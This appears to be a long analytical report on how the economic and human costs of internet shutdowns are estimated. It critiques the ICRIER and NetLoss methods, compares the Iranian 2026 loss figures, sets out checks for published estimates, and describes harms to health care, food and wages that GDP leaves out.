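In 2018 the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a think tank, took a list of actual shutdowns, estimated how much internet traffic each had affected, and used an elasticity to convert that traffic into lost output (Kathuria 2018, *The Anatomy of an Internet Blackout*). Kathuria, Kedia and colleagues (2017) had argued in *Estimating the Value of New Generation Internet Based Applications in India* for measuring usage instead of subscriptions, since some subscribers hardly go online.

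ICRIER counted 16,315 hours of shutdowns between 2012 and 2017 and estimated that they cost India $3.04 billion. Mobile-only cuts accounted for 12,615 hours and $2.37 billion, according to IndiaSpend's *Internet Shutdowns Over 6 Years Cost India 1.2 Times Budget*. Cuts to both mobile and fixed-line internet accounted for the other 3,700 hours and $678 million.

More than a third of the total came from one event, a 2015 mobile shutdown in the western state of Gujarat, which ICRIER estimated at $1.12 billion. Gujarat's annual output was then roughly $150 billion, so the estimated loss equals two to three days of output. Jammu and Kashmir was offline more than ten times as long as Gujarat over the six years, but ICRIER estimated its loss at $610 million.

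ICRIER's elasticities are very large. It estimated that a 10 percent increase in mobile traffic raises India's GDP per person by 1.6 percent, and that a 10 percent increase in all internet traffic raises it by 3.1 percent. Scaling the second estimate proportionally, as Deloitte did with its own elasticities, implies that a complete blackout costs 31 percent of daily GDP. Deloitte put the cost at 0.4 percent for countries with low connectivity, including India.

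The most likely explanation is that prosperity increases traffic, and that the elasticity partly measures this effect rather than the internet's effect on prosperity. Figures from ICRIER's 2017 study support this. Governance Now's *India's App Economy* (2017) reported that Indian internet traffic grew by 17 percent in 2015–16 and that ICRIER attributed $103.9 billion of extra output to this growth. That was about 5 percent of India's GDP, in a year when the economy grew by about 8 percent. Internet traffic is unlikely to have caused more than half of that economic growth.

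ICRIER tried to deal with this problem by using an instrumental variable, something that affects the economy only by changing internet use. Suppose a ship's anchor cuts a cable and takes one state offline. The state's wealth did not cause the accident, so a fall in output afterwards is probably due to the lost connection. The method uses only the changes in internet use that such an instrument explains.

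A poor instrument does not solve the original problem. *Impact of Broadband on the Economy* (Kathuria 2017) describes a related ICRIER study of 19 Indian states from 2001 to 2014, which used the number of internet subscribers two periods later as its instrument. But a state whose economy is growing quickly now will probably have more subscribers in two years because its people have more money. The instrument therefore reflects the same prosperity that the method needs to exclude. The 2018 study may have used a different instrument, but the size of its elasticities suggests that the problem remained.

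Output can also fall by less than internet traffic. On 18 April 2016, during another mobile shutdown in Gujarat, online banking transactions fell by more than 90 percent. Many customers must have made the same payments once service returned. A calculation based on missing traffic counts these delayed payments as part of the loss.

### How NetLoss works

The Internet Society launched NetLoss in June 2023, promising an "unprecedented level of rigor and precision" (Internet Society, 2023). NetLoss starts from data on shutdowns, whereas Deloitte and ICRIER inferred the harm of losing the internet from the benefits of having more of it. This avoids having to assume that losses mirror gains. However, governments often shut down the internet during riots and wars, which damage the economy whether or not anyone can get online, so the effect of the shutdown has to be separated from theirs.

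To separate the two, the Internet Society uses a model with two stages. The first predicts shutdowns from three things:

predicted shutdown = a + b₁ × conflict + b₂ × election + b₃ × shutdown in the past 12 months

Conflict here means the type of violence or unrest in a country that month, such as battles, protests or riots. The election variable is 1 in the month of an election and 0 otherwise. One version of this stage predicts how likely a shutdown is, and another predicts how many days it lasts.

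The second stage relates the predicted shutdown to the economy:

GDP = c + δ × predicted shutdown + effects of other national characteristics

The other characteristics are inflation, education, urbanisation and the ratio of dependants to working-age people. The model also allows for fixed differences between countries, so that a country's existing poverty is not counted as an effect of shutdowns. NetLoss makes similar estimates for unemployment and foreign investment. For GDP, the important result is δ (delta), the effect of one day of shutdown.

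The Internet Society uses elections and past shutdowns as instruments. It reasons that an election can lead a government to shut down the internet but may have no direct effect on the economy, and that past shutdowns reveal a government's policy on censorship.

Finally, NetLoss turns δ into money:

impact = δ × 100 × daily GDP × days × type share

The type share is the number of shutdowns of the same type in a year divided by the number of all shutdowns. NetLoss has only two types, app blocks and everything else.

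### Ten days in India

The Internet Society illustrates the formula with a ten-day total shutdown in India in 2021. It assumes that δ is −0.0000085, that 35 percent of that year's shutdowns were national or regional, and that the rest were app blocks.

1. India's GDP was $10.19 trillion, so its daily GDP was $27.9 billion.
2. Ten days of GDP come to $279 billion.
3. Multiplying by 0.0000085 × 100, or 0.085 percent, gives $237 million.
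4. Multiplying by the type share of 0.35 gives a loss of $83.1 million.

The estimated loss is about $8.3 million a day, or 0.03 percent of daily GDP. The total matches the Internet Society's worldwide estimate only by coincidence. NetLoss measures GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and makes India's economy look about three times as large as it does at market exchange rates. At market exchange rates, the loss is closer to $26 million. Anyone comparing the NetLoss figure with an estimate from COST has to convert it first.

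The third step scales the loss in a way that looks like a mistake. The model uses the logarithm of yearly GDP, so a δ of −0.0000085 should mean that each day of shutdown lowers that year's GDP by 0.00085 percent. For India that is $87 million a day, or $866 million for ten days. The formula instead multiplies by 100 and divides by 365, which cuts the ten-day loss to $237 million before the type share reduces it further. The Internet Society gives no reason for this scaling.

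The type share is even harder to defend, because it makes the estimated cost of one shutdown depend on how many shutdowns of other kinds happened in the same year. If 70 percent of the year's shutdowns had been national or regional, the estimate for the same ten days in India would have been $166 million. In the original example, app blocks made up the other 65 percent, so the formula would put the cost of blocking a single app for ten days at $154 million, nearly twice its estimate for cutting off the whole internet.

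The formula also has no term for the size of the affected area. A regional blackout counts as the same type as a national one, so a ten-day shutdown in one Indian district would appear to cost as much as one across the whole country. A type share might help estimate the average cost of a shutdown whose type is unknown, but people who use a calculator for a particular shutdown normally know its type.

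### Whether elections and past shutdowns are good instruments

Elections can affect the economy directly. Governments often spend more before a vote, investors may wait for the result, and a disputed election can close shops and roads for weeks. If delayed investment or closures reduce output, the model wrongly attributes that loss to shutdowns. If government spending before the vote raises output, the model understates the harm from shutdowns.

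*Net Loss* (Tagat, Phokeer and Kreitem, 2024), the research article behind the calculator, defended the choice by citing evidence that elections had no effect on growth or employment in OECD countries. Most OECD members are wealthy democracies that do not shut down the internet during elections. The article lists four countries that did so in 2021: Niger, the Republic of Congo, Uganda and Zambia.

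Elections were also poor predictors of shutdowns. Tagat and colleagues found only a small link between election months and the likelihood of a shutdown, and it was not statistically significant. In their model of duration, election months were associated with shorter shutdowns. A third possible predictor, experts' ratings of whether a government is technically able to shut down the internet, was not statistically significant either. By far the strongest predictor was a previous shutdown.

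The model therefore depends mainly on past shutdowns, which also have problems. A shutdown in March lowers the same yearly GDP figure that the model uses for September, so it affects the outcome directly. If shutdowns scare off investors for years, as CIPESA argues, the direct effect lasts longer. A country sliding into civil war will also tend to have both repeated shutdowns and falling output. Allowing for fixed differences between countries does not remove this problem, because the country's conditions are changing over time.

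The biggest problem with NetLoss's method may be how it handles conflict. The first stage uses conflict to predict shutdowns, but the published second stage does not control for its effect on GDP. When a riot leads the model to predict a shutdown, some of the riot's damage can be counted as a cost of the shutdown. This would make NetLoss's estimates too high, so its low results probably have another cause.

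Tagat and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and cannot establish the effects of shutdowns. They suggest studying outages that governments did not order, such as those from damaged cables, because their timing does not depend on economic and political conditions. That would be a much better test, although an accidental outage in peacetime may cost less than a shutdown during an uprising.

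### What yearly data can detect

The model uses yearly GDP figures, but most national shutdowns last a day or less. If a country produced nothing for one day, its yearly GDP would fall by 0.27 percent. At Deloitte's highest estimate, 1.9 percent of daily GDP, a one-day blackout would lower yearly GDP by about 0.005 percent. Statistical offices often revise a year's growth by a tenth of a percentage point, about 20 times that amount, or more.

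Yearly data have the advantage of not counting postponed activity as a loss. If customers delay purchases during a shutdown and make them a week later, yearly GDP does not fall. West's formula does not separate postponed activity from lost activity. But the effect of a short shutdown on yearly GDP is so small that it is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened that year.

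The number of observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Tagat and colleagues report 312,675 observations for their main result, but the data cover 92 countries from 2019 to 2022, which gives at most 368 different yearly GDP figures. When they used another method, comparing countries before and after shutdowns, they estimated a 1.1 percent fall in GDP with a standard error of 1.9 percent, which is compatible with a large loss or with none. The main result was also no longer statistically significant once they added a measure of COVID-19 cases.

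Some of the published results cannot be right as stated. Tagat and colleagues write that raising the probability of a shutdown by one percentage point is associated with a 15.6 percent fall in GDP per person. But that figure is their estimate for a change from no chance of a shutdown to certainty, so a one-point rise corresponds to a fall of about 0.16 percent. They also estimate that one more day of shutdown costs an average of $86.58 per person. That is more than a full day's output, since average GDP per person in their data is $21,677 a year, or $59 a day.

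The estimates for individual countries have a similar problem. In their main text, Tagat and colleagues estimate that a one-day shutdown costs India $67.9 million, and they contrast this with COST's estimate of $1.43 billion, which is 21 times as high. Their appendix puts the cost to India at $8.0 billion a day. The main text describes the daily effect as 0.003 percentage points of GDP, but the appendix multiplies GDP by 0.003, which is 0.3 percent. Correcting this would reduce the appendix figure for India to $80 million, close to the main text's estimate. For Iran, the appendix gives $2.4 billion a day, about 86 percent of the daily GDP used in the calculation.

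### The decision to remove NetLoss from view

Later versions of the calculator gave much lower figures. In a policy brief, the Internet Society used NetLoss to estimate that one day without the internet in August 2024 cost Bangladesh $410,943, about a quarter of a cent per person. It called this figure conservative and compared it with the daily wages of 75,000 garment workers. It put the cost of a one-day shutdown in Italy at close to $5 million, while Deloitte estimated $141 million for a highly connected country with about as many people.

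In *Removing links to the NetLoss Calculator* (2026), the Internet Society announced on 1 June 2026 that it would remove NetLoss from its website's main navigation and stop showing the tool's estimates automatically on pages about countries and shutdowns, because recent results were much lower than expected. The NetLoss estimate for Iran was $1 million a day, while press figures ranged from $30 million to $40 million. The Internet Society kept the calculator online so that existing links would still work, but advised caution in using it. It was investigating the cause and looking at other data sets.

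By early December 2026 it appeared to have published no findings. The type share and the unexplained scaling are obvious things to check, since together they reduced the loss in the Indian example from $866 million to $83 million. Undoing a reduction of that size would raise the Iranian figure to about $10 million a day, still well below the press reports. The Internet Society also re-estimates δ every year, and new data could change it a lot because yearly data contain so little information about short shutdowns.

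NetLoss's formula can make an app block more expensive than a blackout, which is a better reason to distrust it than its disagreement with the press. That disagreement alone does not show that NetLoss is wrong. Top10VPN's estimate for Iran falls within the range the Internet Society quoted, but it comes from COST, which has serious problems too. If the Internet Society chooses new data mainly because they bring NetLoss closer to the press figures, NetLoss will no longer be an independent check on those figures.

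## Checking an estimate against other estimates and against records

Iran shut down its internet twice in 2026, and enough officials, business groups and foreign organisations estimated the cost to allow a comparison of their methods within one country. The authorities cut access nationwide on 8 January, eleven days after protests began over the currency's collapse. Traffic started to recover on 23 January, although only approved sites were available, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet traffic recovers 18 days after nationwide shutdown*. The second shutdown began with the US-Israeli attack of 28 February and lasted 88 days, until a partial restoration on 26 May, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026). Cloudflare (2026) found that traffic reached only 40 percent of the year's peak that day.

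Sources disagree even on how long the January shutdown lasted. ASL19's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) counts 20 days, the communications ministry counted 238 hours of complete disruption, and New Lines Magazine reported a nationwide cut of about seven days. The figures probably differ because some include days of partial access and others don't. At a loss of $35 million a day, the total could range from $245 million to $700 million.

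### What the Iranian estimates count

On 26 January the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, estimated the daily damage at 500 billion tomans (one toman is ten rials) to the "core of the digital economy" and 5,000 billion to the whole digital economy, including side effects. CE Report's *Iran’s economy faces massive losses amid prolonged internet shutdown* converts these to $3.5 million and $34.5 million, and explains that the core consists mainly of network operators and related businesses.

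Press reports have confused the cost to the core with the cost to the whole economy. National Herald's *Internet shutdown squeezes Iran’s ailing businesses amid protests, currency slide* reported a deputy minister's estimate that the shutdown cost Iran $2.8 million to $4.3 million a day, and contrasted it with COST's figure of more than $37 million. The deputy minister's range fits the core alone, while COST's figure is for the whole economy.

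Deputy minister Ehsan Chitsaz also put the direct loss to the digital sector at 2,000 billion tomans, or $14.1 million a day, in Iran Daily's *Deputy minister*. According to Bernama's *Iran’s Internet Shutdown Causes Daily Losses Of Over US$20 Million* (2026), Iran's professional body for computer engineers estimated the direct damage to the economy at $20.6 million and named digital companies and IT service providers as the hardest hit.

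The highest of the main estimates came from Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce. He said in April that the direct damage was $30 million to $40 million a day, or $70 million to $80 million including indirect damage.

Several figures that appear separate seem to restate the minister's figure of 5,000 billion tomans a day. ASL19 converts it to about $38 million at the central bank's exchange rate and $32 million at the free-market rate (its text mistakenly gives the second figure in billions). In April Iran International reported official estimates of at least $35 million a day, and an economist in Ameri (2026), in *Iran*, attributed $37.7 million to official figures. Iran Daily's *Prolonged Internet outages push Iran’s digital economy to brink* gives a two-month total of 300,000 billion tomans, which is exactly 60 times the minister's daily figure.

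The estimate of 500 billion tomans a day may be older still. Iran International's *Internet cuts cost Iran tech jobs and $170m in losses, minister says* (2025) reports that in July 2025, after an earlier war, Hashemi put the loss at 150 trillion rials in one month, which is also 500 billion tomans a day. The daily figure was the same for the January shutdown, although that was a different event and prices rose by almost half within a year, so the ministry may have reused its old estimate.

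Agreement between estimates is weak evidence that they are right. ASL19's fact-checking project, Factnameh, multiplied daily GDP by a digital-economy share of 4 percent to get $40.6 million, and noted that this was consistent with the figures from Kolahi and the minister. But the minister's figure includes side effects, while Kolahi's $30 million to $40 million does not. Neither man published his calculations, and COST also relies on the size of the digital economy. All four estimates may use similar data on that sector. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's internet shutdown inflicts $60mn daily economic losses* (2026) gives $50 million to $60 million from macroeconomic data, which would fit a digital-economy share of 5 to 6 percent.

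### Losses as a share of daily GDP

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates Iran's GDP at $371.2 billion, or $1.017 billion a day. The table compares the Iranian estimates with results from other methods used elsewhere. An asterisk marks a percentage calculated from published inputs, and the other percentages are as published by the sources.

| Estimate | Country | Share of daily GDP, % |
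|---|---|---|
| ICRIER, elasticity scaled to a complete blackout | India | 31* |
| West, with multiplier | India | 14* |
| Chamber of Commerce, direct and indirect | Iran | 6.9–7.9* |
| Factnameh | Iran | 4 |
| COST | Iran | 3.7* |
| Chamber of Commerce, direct only | Iran | 2.9–3.9* |
| Minister, whole digital economy and side effects | Iran | 3.4* |
| CIPESA | Kenya | 3.3* |
| Computer engineers | Iran | 2.0* |
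| Deputy minister, digital sector | Iran | 1.4* |
| Deloitte, from low to high connectivity | Examples | 0.4–1.9 |
| Minister, core of the digital economy | Iran | 0.3* |
| NetLoss, ten-day example | India | 0.03* |

Applying the methods to the same country shows how much depends on the choice of method. With a digital-economy share of 4 percent, West's formula gives a loss of $103 million a day for Iran. Deloitte's percentages give $4 million to $19 million, and the percentage in the NetLoss example gives $0.3 million. (The calculator's own estimate for Iran in Mitchell, in *Iran is Losing More than USD $1M GDP Daily from Blocking Internet*, was $720 million over 600 days of mobile outages and blocked services, or $1.2 million a day.)

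Two questionable steps explain part of the spread. West's multiplier raises his result 2.54-fold, and the scaling and type share in NetLoss lower its result tenfold. Without these steps, West's estimate for India would be 5.6 percent and NetLoss's would be 0.31 percent, so the gap would shrink from nearly 500-fold to 18-fold.

The rest of the gap comes mainly from differences in what each method measures. West counts everything the digital economy normally produces. Deloitte counts only the output that extra internet use appears to add, which is less because a business that goes offline can often keep working in some other way. NetLoss counts only losses that still show up in yearly GDP.

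The Iranian percentages also depend on exchange rates. The dollar value of the July 2025 loss implies a rate of about 88,000 tomans to the dollar, whereas CE Report's January conversion implies about 145,000. If the IMF converted annual GDP at a rate close to July's, the minister's wider figure would be 5.6 percent of daily GDP, not 3.4 percent. It is safer to divide a loss in local currency by GDP in local currency.

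Currency changes can also make a shutdown look cheaper over time. COST's estimate for a day offline in Iran was about $61 million in November 2019, according to Statista's *Internet Shutdowns Have Massive Economic Consequences*, and $37 million in 2026. The fall in Iran's GDP in dollars is the more likely explanation, since Iranian businesses are unlikely to have come to depend less on the internet in those years.

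### Records of revenue and payments

After the war, the communications ministry published a tally of losses. Financial Tribune's *Digital Economy in Iran Suffers $374m Loss During War* reports that communications and digital businesses lost 16.32 trillion tomans ($91 million) in revenue, or about $2.2 million a day. That is about 40 days of losses, so the tally covers the fighting but not the remaining weeks of the shutdown. Kolahi's estimate of direct damage is 14 to 18 times as high.

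The tally probably misses many small sellers, since someone who sells clothes from home through Instagram is unlikely to appear in company revenue figures. Phone companies, online shops and large platforms account for 14.26 trillion of the 16.32 trillion tomans. In bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day* (2026), Kolahi said that 300,000 to 500,000 people in small online businesses faced ruin, and that only about 3 percent of digital economy workers had insurance. The tally also leaves out losses in other industries.

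The ministry put the January loss at about 20 trillion tomans ($111 million) over 238 hours, or about 2 trillion tomans a day, which matches the deputy minister's estimate. The January total may be his daily figure multiplied by ten, in which case it cannot confirm his estimate.

Officials explained the lower daily loss in wartime by saying that the restrictions mainly affected international connections while Iran's domestic network kept running, and that many large businesses had moved their databases to Iranian data centres after January. This is plausible, although the ministry is responsible for the domestic network and has an interest in reporting that it worked well. If the explanation is right, multiplying January's daily loss by the length of the second shutdown overstates the total.

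Payment records are less open to interpretation. According to Shafaq News' *Iran internet shutdown drives 7.86% drop in transactions* (2026), the official body that oversees electronic payments recorded 12.66 billion payments over the winter, compared with the 13.4 billion expected from past growth. The shutdowns lasted 41 days that season. If they caused the whole shortfall of about 763 million, and all of it fell on those days, Iranians made about an eighth fewer electronic payments than expected during the shutdowns. A more conservative calculation put the shortfall at 246 million, or about 4 percent of the payments expected on those days.

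The Iranian news agency that published the figures valued the missing payments at between $1.13 billion and $3.48 billion. Neither amount measures lost GDP, because the payment records count both a customer's payment to a grocer and the grocer's payment to a wholesaler.

Some people also paid in cash, and some payments failed for other reasons. Payment Expert's *How payments are collapsing* (2026) describes a missile strike on the digital security centre of Bank Sepah, a large state bank, and malware that stopped the bank from restoring its backups. It also reports that the mobile apps of the two largest banks were offline, but the ministry said electronic banking had stayed active.

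Phone companies' accounts rarely show the effect of a shutdown separately. MTN's *Results overview for the six months ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports that data revenue in Uganda grew by 15.6 percent, although internet disruptions early in the year slowed the growth. The 101-hour election blackout took up 2.3 percent of the half-year, so even losing all data revenue in those hours would have had little effect on the total. An operator can also lose revenue from customers who have already paid. The Internet Society noted that the operator A1 had to refund mobile customers during disruptions in Belarus in 2020.

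MTN also owns 49 percent of Irancell, an Iranian mobile operator, and wrote down that stake by 3.9 billion rand in the same half-year. TechCentral reports that the company attributed the write-down to the war and economic conditions, and that its chief executive pointed to hyperinflation and the fall of the rial. It would therefore be a mistake to count the write-down as a cost of the shutdown.

Surveys can reach businesses that official tallies miss, but the businesses that suffered most have the strongest reason to reply. The Internet Society's *Internet Sales Tumble By Half In Iran By Government Disrupting Access* describes a survey of 104 members of Tehran's technology guild, in which almost half of the internet providers reported a 50 percent drop in sales. A later study, by the Iran Blockchain Association in 2026, combined field data with interviews of executives. bne IntelliNews' *Iran's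 digital economy loses up to IRR7 quadrillion in 70 days* (2026) reports that the association found a 70 percent fall in transaction volumes and estimated the loss at $16.6 million to $44.3 million a day.

These surveys allow a rough check on Factnameh's calculation, which assumes that the digital economy stops completely. If it normally produces $40.6 million a day and loses 50 to 70 percent of that, the direct loss is $20 million to $28 million a day. The computer engineers' estimate falls within this range. Even that is probably too high for the wartime shutdown, because phone companies and domestic platforms kept operating.

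### Submarine cable breaks

Tagat and colleagues recommended studying accidental outages, such as those from damaged submarine cables. In *Digital Disasters*, a paper for the French development research foundation Ferdi, Cariolle (2026) used cable breaks to estimate the effect of lost internet access in 164 economies from 2008 to 2019.

Cariolle's method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in GDP per person in affected countries with the change over the same years in unaffected ones. If both groups are growing by 3 percent a year and growth then falls to 1 percent in the affected countries only, the method attributes the difference of two percentage points to the break. This is valid only if the two groups would have kept growing at the same rate without the break.

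There are good reasons to treat the breaks as accidents. Fishing and anchors cause 70 to 80 percent of cable faults, and a break can disrupt countries far away. In 2017, a fault 3,000 kilometres off Portugal slowed connections in Nigeria. Repair time depends on the weather, the depth of the cable and whether a ship is available, and only 22 of the world's 77 cable ships are designed for repairs. Cariolle also checked the results without incidents linked to sabotage, natural disasters or government shutdowns.

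Ferdi's *Les coûts économiques des ruptures de câbles sous-marins* puts the average repair time for a submarine cable at about eight days. Yet Cariolle estimates that GDP per person was 4 to 6 percent lower four to five years after a break. The estimated loss per break was about 3 percent in countries with occasional disruptions and 8 percent in those with frequent ones. Countries with alternative routes, a domestic internet exchange point and cables with different owners absorbed the shock.

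Cariolle also compared countries along a single cable, Africa Coast to Europe, using satellite measurements of light at night. In countries that lost access, light fell by 12 percent over the fifteen months after a break, relative to countries that stayed connected. Economic capitals recovered quickly, but smaller cities did not. Cariolle attributes this to exporters permanently losing customers and suppliers. Some of the business moves to neighbouring countries, whose GDP rises by 0.5 to 1 percent.

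These losses are very large for such short disruptions. A 5 percent fall in yearly GDP equals about 18 days of output. Spread over an eight-day repair, the loss in one year alone is more than twice daily GDP for each day of disruption. By comparison, West's formula gives a loss of 14 percent of daily GDP for each day of a complete blackout in India.

The estimate has also changed a lot. An earlier draft of *The Growth Costs of Submarine Cable Failures* (Cariolle, 2025) reported a loss of about nine percentage points after six years, using 146 countries. Countries with few cables may also differ from others in ways that affect growth, such as relying on a single export whose price falls. The comparison along one cable handles this better, but it relies on light at night, which is only a rough measure of output. An earlier study of firms by Cariolle, Le Goff and Santoni also used exposure to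 cable faults, and linked a 10 percent increase in email use to a 24 percent increase in sales. An effect that large suggests places with more cable faults differ in other ways too.

It would be unwise to use 4 to 6 percent as the cost of a shutdown, but the study provides evidence that a brief loss of access can do lasting harm, which a calculation based on days offline cannot capture. The study is also relevant to wartime Iran, where the authorities mainly blocked international connections, much as a cable break would. The Iranian shutdown lasted eleven times as long as an average cable repair, which suggests greater harm. But sanctions had already cut off much of Iran's foreign trade, so the country had less trade to lose.

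### Common errors

Many estimates count losses from unrest or war as losses from the shutdown. In January, shops and restaurants in Tehran were open but largely empty, according to National Herald. The currency had collapsed, people were limiting their spending to groceries, and prosecutors had moved to seize the assets of 60 cafes. A restaurant that lost half its customers that month might have lost most of those customers even with a working internet connection.

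The bombing stopped with the ceasefire of 8 April, but the blackout continued for another 48 days, which offers a way to separate their effects. Comparing payments in those weeks with payments just before and after would give a better estimate than any from January or March, although the economy had not recovered from the war. The ministry's tally and the winter payment records end too early for this comparison.

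An estimate can be too high if it counts postponed activity as lost. Web traffic on 23 January reached its highest level since late December, which may mean that people were catching up, though traffic does not show what they bought. But Chitsaz said that businesses need five to six months to regain their earlier revenue, and some will have closed by then. An estimator should look at sales after service returns and subtract from the estimated loss only the postponed purchases that customers later made.

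VPNs reduce the loss when they keep a business running, but they are expensive. One user told Ameri that a gigabyte cost as much as 1 million tomans, a sixteenth of the monthly minimum wage. Although this spending burdens the buyer, it is income for the seller, so subtracting it from GDP would be wrong. VPNs also do little for a shop whose customers are offline, which is why a Tehran shopkeeper who sold through Instagram told Ameri that buying one was pointless.

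Reporters sometimes count the same losses twice. Kolahi's estimate of $70 million to $80 million already included direct losses of $30 million to $40 million, but bne IntelliNews reported indirect costs of up to $80 million on top of those direct losses. Rudaw attributed to the Chamber of Commerce a total of $100 million to $120 million a day, which is the sum of Kolahi's direct figure and his total.

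### Checks to run on a published figure

NetBlocks' total for the second Iranian shutdown, $3.287 billion over 88 days as reported by Independent Persian, is the main example below.

1. Find the original publisher and the method. This figure comes from COST, so another report that uses COST does not confirm it.
2. Recalculate the currency conversion. Iran Daily's *War-inflicted communication infrastructure losses hit $386m* gives the war damage as 68 trillion rials, but the dollar amount is right only if the unit is tomans, which makes the loss ten times as large.
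3. Divide the total by the number of days. The result is $37.35 million for every day of the shutdown, although some businesses had regained access by April.
4. Divide the daily loss by daily GDP. The result here is 3.7 percent, slightly less than the digital economy's 4 percent share. A higher percentage would need evidence of losses in other industries.
5. Compare the loss with normal sales. The economist whom Ameri interviewed put lost income from Instagram, Telegram and WhatsApp in January at $185 million. National Herald cites an estimate of at most $833 million for social media sales in all of 2021, or about $70 million a month. Sales would have to have more than doubled since then for the January figure to be possible.
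6. Check whether the figure is for revenue, profit, payments or value added, and whether it already includes indirect losses. Independent Persian calls the $3.287 billion a direct loss, but COST's method normally includes knock-on losses.
7. List what else happened on the same dates. The first 40 days of this shutdown were also days of war, and COST has no way to separate the effects.
8. Find out whether anyone checked sales after service returned. COST subtracts nothing for postponed activity.
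9. Look for a record of the same kind of loss. The ministry's tally shows that digital businesses lost $2.2 million a day during the fighting, while a complete halt of the digital economy would cost about $40 million. An estimate of direct loss near the top of this range needs evidence that most of the sector had stopped working.

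## Measuring the harm to people that GDP leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of lost output would leave out most of the harm a shutdown does to people. Low earners' lost wages add little to the estimate, and losses without a price add nothing. India's rural employment programme (NREGA) guarantees 100 days of paid work a year at $2.47 to $4.02 a day, depending on the state. If a shutdown cost a million of these workers a day's pay, the loss would be at most about $4 million, or 0.04 percent of India's daily GDP, but many of their households would have no other income that day.

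Statisticians usually value state schools and hospitals at what they cost to run, so measured output hardly changes if pupils miss lessons during a shutdown while their teachers are still paid. If an injury gets worse because nobody could call an ambulance, the extra treatment can even raise GDP.

Most of the evidence on these harms comes from testimony. The UN human rights office based its 2022 report, *Internet shutdowns*, on online consultations and 80 submissions from governments, international bodies and civil society groups. The report described damage to health care, schooling and aid, but could not establish how common the damage was. Access Now's *Annex I* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for measuring the full range of harm, and proposes five categories: physical, psychological, economic, civil and political, and societal. These categories help sort testimony, but adding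 them up would count the same money twice, because lost income is classed as an economic harm and lost GDP as a societal one.

### Emergency care and hospitals

Access Now drew its categories from 121 accounts of life without communications in Gaza and Sudan, gathered between February and May 2024. In Sudan, 75 people filled in an online form. The form got no replies from Gaza, so a local researcher interviewed 46 people there in person. Israeli attacks destroyed much of Gaza's network, and a paramilitary force caused Sudan's 2024 blackout. Neither case exactly fits the definition of a government-ordered shutdown, but losing contact affects people in much the same way whoever causes it.

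On 19 November 2023 a shell injured K., an unemployed resident of the Jabalia refugee camp in northern Gaza. K.'s brothers could not get through to an ambulance, so they used a neighbour's car, which took longer. K. lost a leg. Access Now's *Internet shutdowns in armed conflict* also cites testimony that paramedics at Gaza City's Al-Shifa Hospital had to guess from the sound where bombs had fallen.

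These accounts show how a loss of communications delays care, though they lack testimony from people who died waiting for help. They cannot show how many people died because of the delays, or whether a faster ambulance would have saved K.'s leg, since ambulances also struggle to get through during a bombardment.

Outside war, it is also difficult to separate the harm done by a shutdown from the harm done by other measures. On 5 August 2019 the Indian government cut off landlines, mobile phones and the internet in Jammu and Kashmir as it ended the region's constitutional autonomy. *No Internet Means No Work, No Pay, No Food* (2023), a joint study by Human Rights Watch and India's Internet Freedom Foundation, includes an interview with a doctor at a government hospital, who said that nobody could reach an ambulance, the fire service or the police, and that staff could not find out when they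 were on duty. But the government had also restricted movement and sent in tens of thousands of extra troops, which would have kept some patients at home even if the phones had worked.

Two Indian studies show how large that effect can be without an internet shutdown. *The Impact of General Strike on Government Healthcare Delivery in Kerala State* compared records from public health centres on strike days and ordinary days. Outpatient visits fell significantly on strike days and did not rise the next day to compensate. Emergency visits fell in all seven centres that supplied figures, but the fall was statistically significant in only one. *The effects of India's COVID-19 lockdown on critical non-COVID health care* reports that treatment under government health insurance fell by 51 percent during the national lockdown of 2020, although critical services were officially exempt.

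The Kerala method could work for shutdowns if researchers chose days with few other disruptions. Human Rights Watch and the Internet Freedom Foundation counted 127 shutdowns in India's 28 states between January 2020 and December 2022, 37 of them meant to stop cheating in exams. An exam day usually has no riot or curfew, so researchers could compare that day's hospital records with those from the same weekday a week earlier. The result would probably understate the harm of a long shutdown, because exam shutdowns tend to be short and people who know the timetable can plan around them.

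Another comparison is the April 2025 power failure in Portugal, which took down mobile networks, landlines and the internet and for a time left people unable to reach the 112 emergency number. *When the lights went out* describes hospitals that lost their systems for patient records, prescribing and imaging within minutes and could not coordinate with one another. The health minister said that staff later dealt with every missed call. Portugal had no war or unrest that could also explain the harm, but the hospitals had lost mains electricity too, so the case overstates what a shutdown alone would do.

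### Money and food

Cash was scarce in wartime Sudan, and many people came to rely on Bankak, a banking app, to buy food and receive money from relatives. Activations of the app rose by 85 percent during the war. In early February 2024 the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army, seized control of internet providers in Khartoum, and about two-thirds of the population lost access for more than a month. People told Access Now that they had cut their daily meals. One labourer could not send money to parents who both had diabetes and could not afford enough food.

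Little of this enters GDP. Money from a relative abroad is not part of a country's output, and neither is a gift within a family, so losing either lowers GDP only by reducing what the recipients buy. The testimony probably leaves out the people with the least money and the worst internet connections, because the form had to be filled in online and some of the respondents were Sudanese living abroad. War and looting had also made food scarce before the blackout began.

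Internet shutdowns also disrupt aid work. The UN human rights office cites aid workers in Somalia who had trouble collecting data and monitoring deliveries, and local groups in Myanmar that could not seek or receive funds. It does not say how many people went without help in either case.

In India a shutdown can stop food rations. Shops that sell subsidised grain must check each customer's fingerprint against a national database, using a machine that connects through a mobile SIM card. One shopkeeper in Rajasthan told Human Rights Watch that he could not hand out any rations during a four-day shutdown in July 2022. Most cardholders are entitled to 5 kilograms a month, and the poorest households to 35 kilograms per card.

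S.A., a 45-year-old labourer in the same state, went to her ration shop on three consecutive days and got no wheat. The shop distributes rations on only a few days each month, so she lost the whole month's supply and borrowed grain to feed her family. An estimate that multiplies a daily loss by the number of days offline would miss most of her loss. GDP would barely fall either, because the unsold grain counts as stock and only the shopkeeper's commission is lost.

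### Wages and informal work

Since January 2023, every NREGA worksite has had to record attendance twice a day through a phone app that takes a photograph and logs its location, and many sites already used the app in 2022. A supervisor in Rajasthan said that her workers were paid for only 12 of the 15 days they worked in July 2022, because the internet had failed on the other three. In Haryana, an official told another supervisor to stop work during a shutdown because workers couldn't be paid without online attendance. Stopping work lowers GDP slightly, but leaving people unpaid for finished work doesn't, because the road or ditch still gets built and the workers have in effect lent or given their labour to the state.

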